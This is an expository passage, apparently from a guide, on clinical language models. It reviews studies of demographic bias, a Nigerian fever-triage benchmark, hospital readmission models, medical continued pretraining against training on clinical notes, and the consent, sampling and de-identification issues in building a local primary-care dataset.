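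The evidence that models lack population statistics is stronger. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested them against ten US datasets, several of them national health surveys. One example is the chance that a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a body mass index of 29 has diabetes. A score of 0 meant that a model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant that its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the dataset. On questions that combined two to five characteristics, giving everyone the national average scored 46, and no model did meaningfully better. The best models tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are now out of date. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

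### Simulated patients

Asking a model to invent patients can also show what it has learned about a disease. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had OLMo-7B write 1,000 descriptions of people with multiple sclerosis. Women made up 94% of these patients, compared with about 76% in US studies. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%. Some exaggeration is normal because these models usually run at a temperature below 1, which favours the more likely option, but the temperature of 0.7 used in the main experiments would by itself raise 76% only to about 84%.

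Telling a model to match real patient demographics doesn't reliably work. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to match US racial distributions for ten diseases. None of the models matched the distribution for any of the diseases. The task was hard because the models wrote each case separately and couldn't keep a running count.

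Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four inexpensive models to fill in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as 120 kinds of people would. Individually the answers looked sensible; for example, 97% of the simulated patients with raised scores had the core symptoms that a diagnosis requires. Yet 18.2% of the simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults, and a doctor who read the cases one by one would be unlikely to notice the excess. Half the simulated patients were transgender, so the sample was not representative, but the cisgender patients also scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with survey data.

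The medical specialty can also influence what a model assumes about a patient. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, removed the patient's sex from 50 cases in which it made no difference to the diagnosis. Four models labelled every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so these results are based on very few cases, each repeated ten times. When the models could decline to answer, GPT-4o-mini always declined and the other three usually did.

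A model may use information when diagnosing a real patient that it ignores when inventing one. Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, tested diagnosis with 52 short cases. Gemini Ultra, now several generations old, named the right disease 46.8% of the time from symptoms alone. It did best when it also had the patient's location and risk factors. Changing the location to San Francisco made it less accurate, especially when it had little other information.

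That drop is partly a good sign, because most of these diseases are rare in San Francisco and a model that accounts for local frequencies should diagnose them less readily there. Stating the location is therefore a rough form of the prior correction, although nobody can check what frequencies the model used.

### Fever in Nigerian primary care

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the kind of case in the malaria example. Community health workers run most of Nigeria's primary health centres, and fever without an obvious cause accounts for an estimated 20% to 30% of outpatient visits. A program generated the benchmark's 200 synthetic cases from summary statistics on details such as age, symptoms and malaria test results from 1,200 real visits to 19 centres in Oyo State in April 2026. For each case, the model had to choose between emergency referral, same-day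 referral and treatment at the centre.

| Model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% |

The last two models almost never answered in the required format. The limit of 150 tokens per reply may have cut them off while they were still reasoning.

All six models had a perfect safety score, meaning that they never chose local treatment for any of the 100 emergencies. However, the scoring program treated any unreadable answer as safe, which is how the last two models got perfect scores. A program that sent every patient to hospital as an emergency would also have a perfect safety score, and it would be right in 50% of cases, more than either Llama 3 model. The benchmark doesn't report how often models referred patients unnecessarily, although a needless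 journey to hospital can be a serious expense for a family.

The case mix is also unusual for primary care. Half the cases are emergencies and 15% are bacterial meningitis, while no category covers ordinary viral infections. Gabriel and colleagues say this reflects what the centres saw. Perhaps the health workers used the software mainly for patients who worried them. In a clinic where 5% of fevers were emergencies, the program that refers everyone would be right 5% of the time instead of 50%, so accuracy on this benchmark is a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary day.

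The paper's author alone decided the right answers, and no panel of doctors checked them. The author also discloses founding Iyawo, the decision-support product that collected the data and runs on Claude Sonnet, the highest-scoring model. The author attributes Claude's lead partly to built-in clinical guidelines. But all six models received the same prompt, which named the guidelines without including their text, so the results can't show that built-in guidelines help.

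### One model in four New York hospitals

Differences between patient populations can affect a model's performance even within one city. In a New York study by Rahman and colleagues, a BERT model predicted readmission usefully at Hospital 1 but performed close to chance at Hospital 4. These results come from hospitals, and the researchers caution that outpatient notes may differ.

Hospitals 3 and 4, which had the lowest AUCs, supplied far fewer notes for fine-tuning. But when the researchers fine-tuned on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, the model still did better at Hospital 1, so the number of notes wasn't the only reason performance differed between hospitals.

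Time also mattered at Hospital 4, where the AUC was 70.9% on notes from the same period as the training data but 51.2% on later ones. The model had therefore learned something useful about that hospital that did not carry over to new patients in the following six months. The study gives no confidence intervals for these AUCs, so some of the drop could be due to chance if few of the later notes came from Hospital 4.

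Rahman and colleagues tried three alternatives to fine-tuning one model on everyone's notes. The first was to fine-tune a separate model on each hospital's own notes. The second, for the two small hospitals, was to add notes from elsewhere whose embeddings closely resembled their own. The third was to sort all the notes into four clusters of similar patients and fine-tune a model for each. These are the AUCs on the later notes:

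| Hospital | Own notes for fine-tuning | One shared model | Own notes only | Similar notes added | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% | not tried | 70.0% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% | not tried | 66.5% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

Using only a hospital's own notes helped most at the small hospitals and made almost no difference at the large ones. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 11.74%, but this is relative to the starting AUC. At Hospital 4, the AUC rose by six percentage points, from 51.2% to 57.2%, which is still too low to be of much use.

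Local fine-tuning also brought predicted readmission rates closer to actual rates at three of the four hospitals. The average gap fell from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4.

Adding similar notes expanded each small hospital's training set to more than 100,000 notes. This raised the AUC by about four points on notes from the same period but lowered it on later ones. A developer who tested only on the earlier period would have adopted a method that made the model worse for new patients. Clustering lowered the AUC at every hospital except Hospital 3, where it rose by 0.4 points.

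### Why a model does worse for some patients

When a model is less accurate for one group of patients than another, the cause may be too few training examples from that group, disease frequencies in the training data that don't match the group's, or cases that are hard to predict in any setting. These causes need different remedies, although people often call all of them bias.

The most familiar problem is having too few examples, in tests as well as training data. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 39 queries (0.21%) in a large collection of health benchmarks mentioned malaria. Only 4.6% explicitly mentioned people over 65, although older adults visit doctors more than any other age group in the United States. A model could fail all these patients without much effect on its overall score.

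Small groups also make results unreliable. In the New York study, the AUC was 57.8% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who had 704 fine-tuning notes, and 81.3% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who had 1,068. With so few patients, either figure could be far off, and the true difference is probably smaller.

More data helps with this problem only if it comes from the right sources. Maslenkova and colleagues found that models pretrained on their medical corpus, HC4, recommended opioids too often for some ethnic groups and too rarely for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns, so switching large corpora may replace one set of errors with another.

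Wrong frequencies can harm a group even when the training data contains plenty of examples. If OLMo's diagnoses of multiple sclerosis reflected a patient population that was 6% male, when the true figure is 24%, they would underestimate a man's odds of having the disease by a factor of four. Training on more text of the same kind would reinforce the error. To fix it, developers can correct the frequencies, as in the malaria example, or choose training cases in realistic proportions.

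*Aletheia* (2026), an offline diagnostic tool, weights 50 conditions by how common they are in East Africa, but the weights run only from 3 to 5. If the number of training cases were proportional to these weights, malaria would appear in the training data at most 1.7 times as often as any other condition. The real differences in frequency are far larger.

Readmission is harder to predict for some patients, whatever the training data. Almost half the fine-tuning notes in the New York study were for patients over 60, yet the AUC for this group was 64.8%, compared with 80.8% for those aged 18 to 35. The AUC also fell from 74.8% among patients with the fewest other illnesses to 58.1% among those with the most. A likely reason is that age and illness are good predictors of readmission, so they help a model distinguish a frail 85-year-old from a healthy 30-year-old but not from another frail 85-year-old.

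The same explanation may account for much of the gap between insurance types. The AUC was 65.2% for patients with government cover and 76.4% for those with private cover. The government group included Medicare, the US programme for people over 65. Rahman and colleagues did not compare patients of the same age and health across insurance types, so the study can't show whether insurance itself affects the AUC.

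Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across different thresholds, the model did 2.6 times as well as guessing for patients with the fewest other illnesses but only 1.3 times as well for those with the most. The score itself rose from 24% in the first group to 43% in the second, which seems to reverse the pattern. But guessing scores about as high as the share of patients who are readmitted, which also rose, from 9% to 33%.

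Extra notes or corrected frequencies would do little for patients like these, but new information might help, such as whether anyone can look after them at home. A general practice with many older patients should expect a lower AUC than one with a wide range of ages, even if the model works equally well for similar patients in both.

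## Further training on general medical text compared with clinical notes

A developer who wants a model for a clinic can start from one already trained further on medical text, such as BioMistral, Meditron or OpenBioLLM. Most of these models learned from journal articles, exam questions or both. The general model each one started from, called its base model, is usually available too, so researchers can test whether the medical training made it better at reading clinical notes.

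### How continued pretraining works

Continued pretraining has the same objective as the original pretraining. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, so the model assigns higher probability to the new text. If that text consists of journal articles, the model gets better at predicting what a researcher would write next.

A chat model has usually learned to follow instructions and answer in a requested format. Further training on journal articles can damage these skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The articles rarely require either skill, and the training objective does not reward the model for keeping them. Because the model uses the same parameters for every task, adjustments that make the articles more probable can make it worse at other tasks.

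Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing general text into the new corpus. If half the training text is general, the program minimises

0.5 × medical loss + 0.5 × general loss

and an adjustment that helps with medical text but does equal harm elsewhere no longer lowers the total.

They can also merge the further-trained model with the original, which requires no more training. The simplest merge averages each parameter across the two models. A common alternative is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which treats the two sets of parameters as arrows and moves along the arc between them:

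merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × original + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × further-trained

Here Ω is the angle between the arrows, and t runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the further-trained model). If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, their plain average has a length of 0.71, while SLERP keeps the length at 1. Neither method guarantees that the merged model will have the skills of both models.

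### Medical models against their base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models with their base models, mostly versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tests included exam-style questions and eight sets of questions about clinical notes, such as whether a note shows that the patient has asthma. Because small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, the researchers tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model and kept the best. They counted a win or loss only when the difference was statistically significant.

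| Test | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam-style questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

After fine-tuning, the medical models had a consistent advantage only on exam-style questions, and it averaged 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, fine-tuning brought both kinds of model to a similarly high level.

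In two of the note-based sets, models had to identify what an acronym meant in a clinical snippet, as with "MS". With three examples in the prompt and every acronym weighted equally, none of the ten medical models beat its base model on one set, and three did on the other. After fine-tuning, each medical model was nearly indistinguishable from its base model.

Two models seemed to be exceptions. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on seven of the eight note-based sets, and Med42-v1-70B beat the same base model on six. However, Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have lost partly because it answered in the wrong format. When the prompt included examples of the format, Clinical-Camel lost on two of the three sets short enough to test this way, although Med42-v1 still won on two. After fine-tuning, both medical models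 tied with Llama 2 on all eight sets.

Developers have often reported much larger benefits from medical training. Jeong and colleagues show how such results can arise. When they optimized the prompt only for the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical models' win rate on exam-style questions, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. On one set of questions, the best prompts for Clinical-Camel and Llama 2 differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

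A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good, especially on the smallest note-based set, which had only 105 test questions. The ten models also differ in their medical training. Some had continued pretraining on PubMed articles, while others were trained largely on exam questions and conversations. The study lists no collection of clinical notes among the disclosed training sources. General corpora often include PubMed, so some of the medical models may have been trained further on text that was already in their base models' training data.

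An earlier comparison reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of tasks. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, used published case challenges from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and tasks based on patient records. These are the results for the two OpenBioLLM models and the Llama 3 models they came from:

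| Task | OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B | OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA cases, accuracy | 66.4% | 65.0% | 17.9% | 57.1% |
| NEJM cases, accuracy | 74.1% | 74.6% | 30.0% | 64.3% |
| Listing a patient's problems from a note, F1 for medical terms | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Recognising that a record lacks the answer, accuracy | 62.9% | 91.7% | 1.6% | 56.3% |
| Assigning exact ICD-10 codes, F1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

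The large medical model matched its base model on the journal cases but did much worse on the tasks that required working with a record. The fourth row is particularly important for a clinic, where a record often doesn't contain the answer. The published version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), also reports that biomedical models were more likely to hallucinate, or make up information.

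Some of the lowest scores probably reflect trouble following instructions rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Meditron-7B scored 2.4% on a task with three possible answers, where guessing would give about 33%. Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Dorfner and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, which may have exaggerated some gaps. There were also exceptions. For example, Med42-70B scored 56.5% on the NEJM cases, compared with 43.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

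Dorfner and colleagues tentatively suggest that continued pretraining causes more forgetting than fine-tuning alone, but their scores give this little support. On the NEJM cases, OpenBioLLM-8B, which they class as fine-tuned only, scored 34 points below its base model, while BioMistral-7B, which had continued pretraining, scored 9 points below its own.

### Continued pretraining in German and Italian

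Medical training might help more in a language the base model has seen less of. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in German in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They used a classifier to select 7.3 million medical documents, containing 5.1 billion words, from a large crawl of the German web. They trained three general models on this text for two passes, then merged each with its original version using SLERP.

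| Model | Medical exams: original | Further trained | Merged | Maths: original | Further trained | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 58.2% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 53.8% | 56.9% |

The two small models gained about six points on the exams. Medical content accounted for only part of this gain, because Qwen gained 2.6 points from training on the same amount of unfiltered German web text. The largest model gained little on the exams and lost 11 points in maths, a clear case of forgetting. Merging recovered only about three of those points.

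The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to German medical questions. The merged Qwen model beat its original in 66% of comparisons, but the merged 24B model lost to its original. According to GPT-4.1, the merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original, which would make the merged model unusable in a German clinic.

Doll and colleagues show that small models can learn more German medicine from web text, but they did not test clinical notes. Their exam questions were translated, and a language model judged the longer answers.

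The Italian study *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues, 2026) combined 280 million words of mainly scientific and educational text with 126 million words of real records from one hospital's emergency department, including triage assessments, nursing notes and discharge letters. The team continued pretraining six small models on the combined text, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as finding symptoms in a case report and answering exam questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same six models without the extra pretraining.

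| Model | Fine-tuning only | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 55.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 61.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 63.9 | 57.9 |

Continued pretraining helped one model and made the other five worse. Even the instruction-tuned Gemma model improved on only two of the five kinds of task.

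This is weak evidence against training on notes. The researchers did not train on the notes and the scientific text separately, so either could have caused the losses. The fine-tuning tasks came mainly from case reports, drug leaflets and exams, which gave the models little opportunity to use what they had learned about emergency-department shorthand. The training settings may also have contributed to the losses. The highest learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was ten times the German study's, and large adjustments can increase forgetting.

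### Pretraining on hospital notes

Results are better when researchers pretrain on a large number of notes and test on notes from the same source. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes versions of T5, an older family of language models, trained only on MIMIC's Boston hospital notes. After fine-tuning, the version with 770 million parameters did about as well as a general T5 model with 3 billion. On questions about radiology reports, for example, its F1 was 0.745, compared with 0.729 for the larger model. With a smaller T5 model, the researchers gained less by training the general version further on notes than by training from scratch on notes, but they suspect this was because they chose the learning rate poorly. All the tests used text from MIMIC, so they don't show whether the advantage would hold at another hospital.

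Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, compared different kinds of pretraining text on one task. They pretrained NYUTron, a BERT model with 109 million parameters, on 7.25 million notes from the NYU Langone health system in New York. They fine-tuned NYUTron and several other models to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

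NYUTron's AUC was 79.9% when it was fine-tuned on all the labelled notes. Models pretrained on web or biomedical text scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower, about the same as a model with no pretraining. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUC of 75%, while the model without pretraining needed about 100,000.

Another model was pretrained partly on clinical notes from the University of Florida. NYUTron outperformed it with 1,000 labelled examples, but the lead disappeared as the number of examples grew, and the Florida model scored 80.1% with the full set. Results with 1,000 examples varied widely between runs, so the size of NYUTron's early lead is uncertain. On this evidence, pretraining on clinical notes matters more than whether the notes come from the local hospital, provided there are enough local labels for fine-tuning.

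NYUTron also worked on new patients. The team ran it on 29,286 discharges between January and April 2022 without letting it influence care. It flagged 82% of the patients who were readmitted within 30 days, but only about one flag in five was correct.

### Lang1 and its tests

The same research group later built Lang1, a family of models that generate text. Jiang and colleagues pretrained the models from scratch, drawing equally from 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. The main version, with one billion parameters, trained on 314.5 billion tokens, or about two passes through the notes and a quarter of a pass through the web text.

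The group's test suite, ReMedE, covers five hospital tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay and insurance denial, and estimating the burden of a patient's chronic illnesses. The test notes date from 2024, after the pretraining data ends. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Preparation for the tasks | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1B | Fine-tuned | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70B | Fine-tuned with LoRA | 80.5% |
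| Llama 3.2, 1B | Fine-tuned | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | None | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | None | 59.5% |

Lang1 also beat Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B, which is Llama 3.2 1B with continued pretraining on biomedical text. Lang1 led by 17.9 percentage points with 100 labelled examples and stayed ahead at every sample size up to 362,259. For these tasks, biomedical text was therefore a poor substitute for clinical notes as pretraining data.

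However, pretraining on notes was not enough without fine-tuning. Lang1's predictions stayed close to chance or worse throughout pretraining, even as its reading comprehension improved. The general models had the same difficulty with most of the tasks, but not with predicting death in hospital. DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% on that task without fine-tuning, 1.7 points below the fine-tuned Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because published case reports describe the signs of impending death well.

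The comparison with the 70B model was not quite equal. Lang1's fine-tuning could change all its parameters, while the 70B model's used LoRA, which takes less compute and trains only a small set of added parameters. Fine-tuning for every model also used only the first 512 tokens of each note, or about 380 words, while the readmission notes average about 1,000 words. Using the full note made no significant difference without fine-tuning, but a large model might still benefit more from the rest of the note after fine-tuning.

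ReMedE's notes come from the same health system that supplied Lang1's pretraining data. To check whether the model worked elsewhere, the researchers used it to predict readmission from Boston notes in an older version of MIMIC. Fine-tuning on the Boston notes gave an AUROC only 1.2 points higher than fine-tuning on the New York ones. Lang1 also outperformed Llama 3.2 1B on the Boston notes, so its advantage extended beyond New York. Both sets of notes come from large American hospital systems, though, so neither result is much evidence of how the model would perform in a general practice.

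Training Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 high-end graphics processors and cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices. Jiang and colleagues report that continuing to pretrain an existing open model costs less, but that the benefits level off sooner.

### Why the results differ

Jeong and colleagues found that medical training gave almost no benefit on clinical notes, while Lang1 had a large advantage. This difference is probably due mainly to the training text. The NYUTron experiment kept the task and the labelled examples the same, and found that training on notes helped but training on biomedical articles did not. Articles contain few of the abbreviations and fragments that are common in patients' records.

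The benefit also depends on the task, and hospital data may help more with predicting outcomes than with finding information in a note. A model that has to say whether a note mentions asthma can usually find the answer in the text, and a strong general model can already do this well. To predict whether a patient will return within 30 days, a model has to learn from many past patients which details tend to come before a return. Those patterns depend partly on how a hospital writes its notes and when it sends people home. The T5 results suggest that training on notes can also help with reading tasks, but those models were much smaller than today's and had more room to improve.

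The general models in all these comparisons are now out of date. Nobody has published ReMedE scores for the current frontier models, which may read hospital notes much better than GPT-4o did. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, a large, open general model from OpenAI, to predict outcomes directly, using questions about what happened next in completed patient records. The model improved substantially and slightly outperformed GPT-5. This result supports training on local outcomes, but it does not show whether pretraining on notes would have helped further.

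A single general practice has too little text to repeat the New York experiments. If each of its 10,000 patients generated as many words as the median Dutch asthma patient, 318 a year, the practice would need about 1,300 years to match the 4.1 billion words used to pretrain NYUTron, and about 40 years to match the Italian emergency department's 126 million. It would have to pool its records with many other practices or use a model already pretrained on clinical notes elsewhere.

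Models trained on clinical notes are hard to obtain because they can reveal details of the patients whose records were used. The University of Florida team, for instance, did not release its largest models. For institutions with limited computing power, Jiang and colleagues recommend taking a model pretrained elsewhere, preferably on clinical notes, and fine-tuning it on local examples.

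## Collecting a local dataset

A group of practices with too few notes for pretraining may have enough to fine-tune a model, or at least to test one. Suppose six general practices want a model that reads patients' online requests and flags those that need a phone call the same day. They have 40,000 requests from the past two years, but nobody recorded which were urgent. Mistakes made while building a dataset from these requests are hard to spot later, because a test set from the same collection usually contains the same mistakes.

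### Defining the task and the patients

The practices need to decide what text the model will receive and what it must output. If it will receive requests before anyone has replied, the training examples can't include the doctor's reply. A request followed by "spoke to pt, ambulance called" is easy to classify, so a model trained on such examples would do well in testing but badly in use.

The examples should also cover the patients the model will serve. In *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, Nazar recommends using data from a population representative in age, gender, ethnicity, income and location, and including varied forms of medical text, such as conversations and notes.

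Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. It requires their training, validation and test data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained such a system on Boston hospital notes and sold it to Dutch practices would have to explain why those notes were suitable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for how closely the data must match the setting. As passed in 2024, it applied the requirement to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the 2027 date may no longer apply.

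In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to record 800 consultations by community health workers in Rwanda, who are often the first people patients see and have little formal clinical training. GPT-4, now an old model, is given a transcript of each consultation with the health worker's decision removed, and generates its own decision on whether to refer the patient to a health facility. Doctors then judge both decisions. The recordings are for testing a model, but collecting training data involves much the same steps.

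Patients of any age with a new complaint can take part, but the plan excludes emergencies and injuries. This is understandable, since getting consent could delay urgent care, but it means the recordings can't be used to test whether GPT-4 recognises an emergency. The plan also excludes patients who could not go to a health centre if referred, the people for whom a referral is least useful.

### Sampling sites, clinicians and seasons

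The easiest sample to collect for the six practices would be the last three months of requests from whichever practice is keenest to take part. If those months were in winter, the sample would include many coughs and little hay fever. The model would also learn the habits of only a few doctors.

Menon and colleagues chose two districts that differ in how health workers keep records. In largely rural Nyabihu, more than 900 health workers already used a smartphone app that guides their decisions, while those in Musanze still worked on paper. The researchers planned to draw 50 health workers at random from a list in each district and collect about ten consultations from each worker, allowing for a fifth to drop out.

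Spreading the recordings over many people matters because consultations by the same person tend to be alike. If m is the number of consultations from each worker and ρ is the correlation between two consultations by the same worker, then n consultations give about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Then 400 consultations from 40 workers are worth about 211 independent ones, while 400 from four workers are worth only 37. The Rwandan team's own estimates varied widely for this reason. To detect a 15-point improvement in referral decisions, they calculated that they would need between 147 and 1,064 consultations, depending partly on how strongly each worker's consultations resembled one another.

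The plan captures seasonal variation less well. Recruitment began in July 2025 and the team expected results by December, so the recordings cover less than half a year. They also come only from the north-west of the country, where both districts are located.

Another drawback of a random sample is that it contains few examples of anything rare. If 200 of the 40,000 requests are in Polish, a random sample of 1,000 would include about five. The practices could deliberately take 100 Polish requests and 900 others, but they would need to record that they had done so. Each Polish request in the sample then represents two in the full collection, and each of the others represents about 44. Calculating an error rate from the sample without those weights would count Polish requests as 10% of the practices' work, when they are 0.5%.

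### Permission to use the records

In the Rwandan study, each patient gives written consent on a form in Kinyarwanda before the recording starts. A parent or guardian consents for anyone under 18, and children aged 12 and over must also agree. The protocol prohibits sharing the data with outside AI developers or using it for anything beyond the study, so a company would need new permission to fine-tune a model on the recordings. Asking for consent can also change the sample, because patients with an embarrassing or frightening problem may be more likely to refuse.

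Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that UK law makes each general practice the data controller for its own patients' records. The partners who run the practice decide what to share and are legally accountable for it. Each of the six practices would therefore have to decide separately whether to share its data, and any of them could later withdraw. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, encouraged GPs in England to stop sharing patient data outside their practices for a month. Tonkin (2026), in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, links this to a dispute over the GP contract. A project that relied on a steady supply of new notes would have lost that supply, even though AI was not the cause.

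Developers can avoid negotiating with every practice by using a large research database, but access is hard to get. *SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) gives the UK's Clinical Practice Research Datalink and the Dutch IPCI database as examples of primary care collections that restrict access. The Dutch studies of asthma and lung cancer patients show that researchers can get permission to work on GPs' free text, but they can't share the notes, so other developers can't train on them.

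England also has a national collection of GP data, but it holds codes, not the free text in which doctors describe most symptoms.

### The dispute over Foresight

Even coded data can cause a serious dispute. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on the health records of almost everyone in England. It works like a language model, but predicts the next event in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure computing environment, and neither the data nor the model could leave it. They hoped to add clinicians' notes later.

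Part of the data came from GP records that NHS England had collected for COVID-19 research. The BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known the records were being used to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that in June 2025 their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England said that patient privacy was central to the work and that strict controls kept the data secure.

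NHS England stressed that the records carried no names and were well protected, but the GPs were worried about how the data would be used. RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", and better security would not settle that. The case for Foresight is that data on a whole population includes minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets miss. But patients who stop trusting their GP with information may stop giving it, which would make every later dataset worse.

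The project was still paused in the second half of 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. medConfidential is a campaign group strongly opposed to Foresight, and its account is one-sided, but it quotes from a preprint that the researchers released in August 2026. The researchers had trained several versions of the model and measured its predictions before they lost access, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. medConfidential also reports in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that nobody has submitted the project for approval since. Outsiders therefore have no checked results to judge Foresight's performance by.

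medConfidential also says the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller, and that this removed the basis of the BMA's complaint. The ICO's reasoning is hard to check. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), a log entry about a request for its correspondence with NHS England on Foresight, shows that it withheld part of the material.

Since February 2026, new government directions have let NHS England share the coded GP data it collected for COVID-19 with other health research (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). A study can receive data only on its own participants, who must have given explicit consent unless they lack the capacity to do so. Three large studies, including UK Biobank, were seeking approval in March 2026. Foresight used the records of millions of people who had not joined any study, so it has no obvious route to wider use under these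 directions.

### Removing identifiers

Once they have permission, the six practices have to remove names, addresses and other identifying details from the requests. Software can do most of this, but even a small error rate can leave many names in a large dataset. If half of the 40,000 requests contain a name and the software finds 99% of them, 200 names remain.

A request can identify a patient even after every name is removed, for example if it comes from "the only vet in the village" or mentions a well-known local accident. Linking records makes this worse, because someone who recognises one event can then see the rest of the patient's history. medConfidential makes this point about Foresight's data, which it says is still legally personal data even without names.

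De-identification software can also remove too much. It may treat "Parkinson" or "Graves" as a surname and delete the diagnosis. Deleting place names protects patients but removes the clue that someone with a fever has just come back from a region with malaria. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days preserves the time between events but hides the season. Replacing names with realistic invented ones, rather than a fixed symbol as in MIMIC, keeps the text closer to live requests and makes any real name the software missed harder to recognise as real.

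Recordings need more preparation than text. In Rwanda, software transcribes each consultation and translates it from Kinyarwanda into English. Kinyarwanda speakers check the transcripts against a random 20% of the recordings, and an error rate of 15% or more triggers a review. A low error rate can still hide serious mistakes, since losing the word "no" from "no fever" barely changes the rate but reverses the finding. If the doctors on the panel read the same faulty transcript as GPT-4, they will probably agree with its conclusion, and nobody will notice the mistake.

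### Labelling rules and agreement

Labellers need written rules for cases where sensible people would disagree, such as whether to label a message urgent when a patient requests a repeat inhaler with one dose left, or reports chest pain that went away last week. Without written rules, each labeller will invent their own, and the model will learn a mixture of them.

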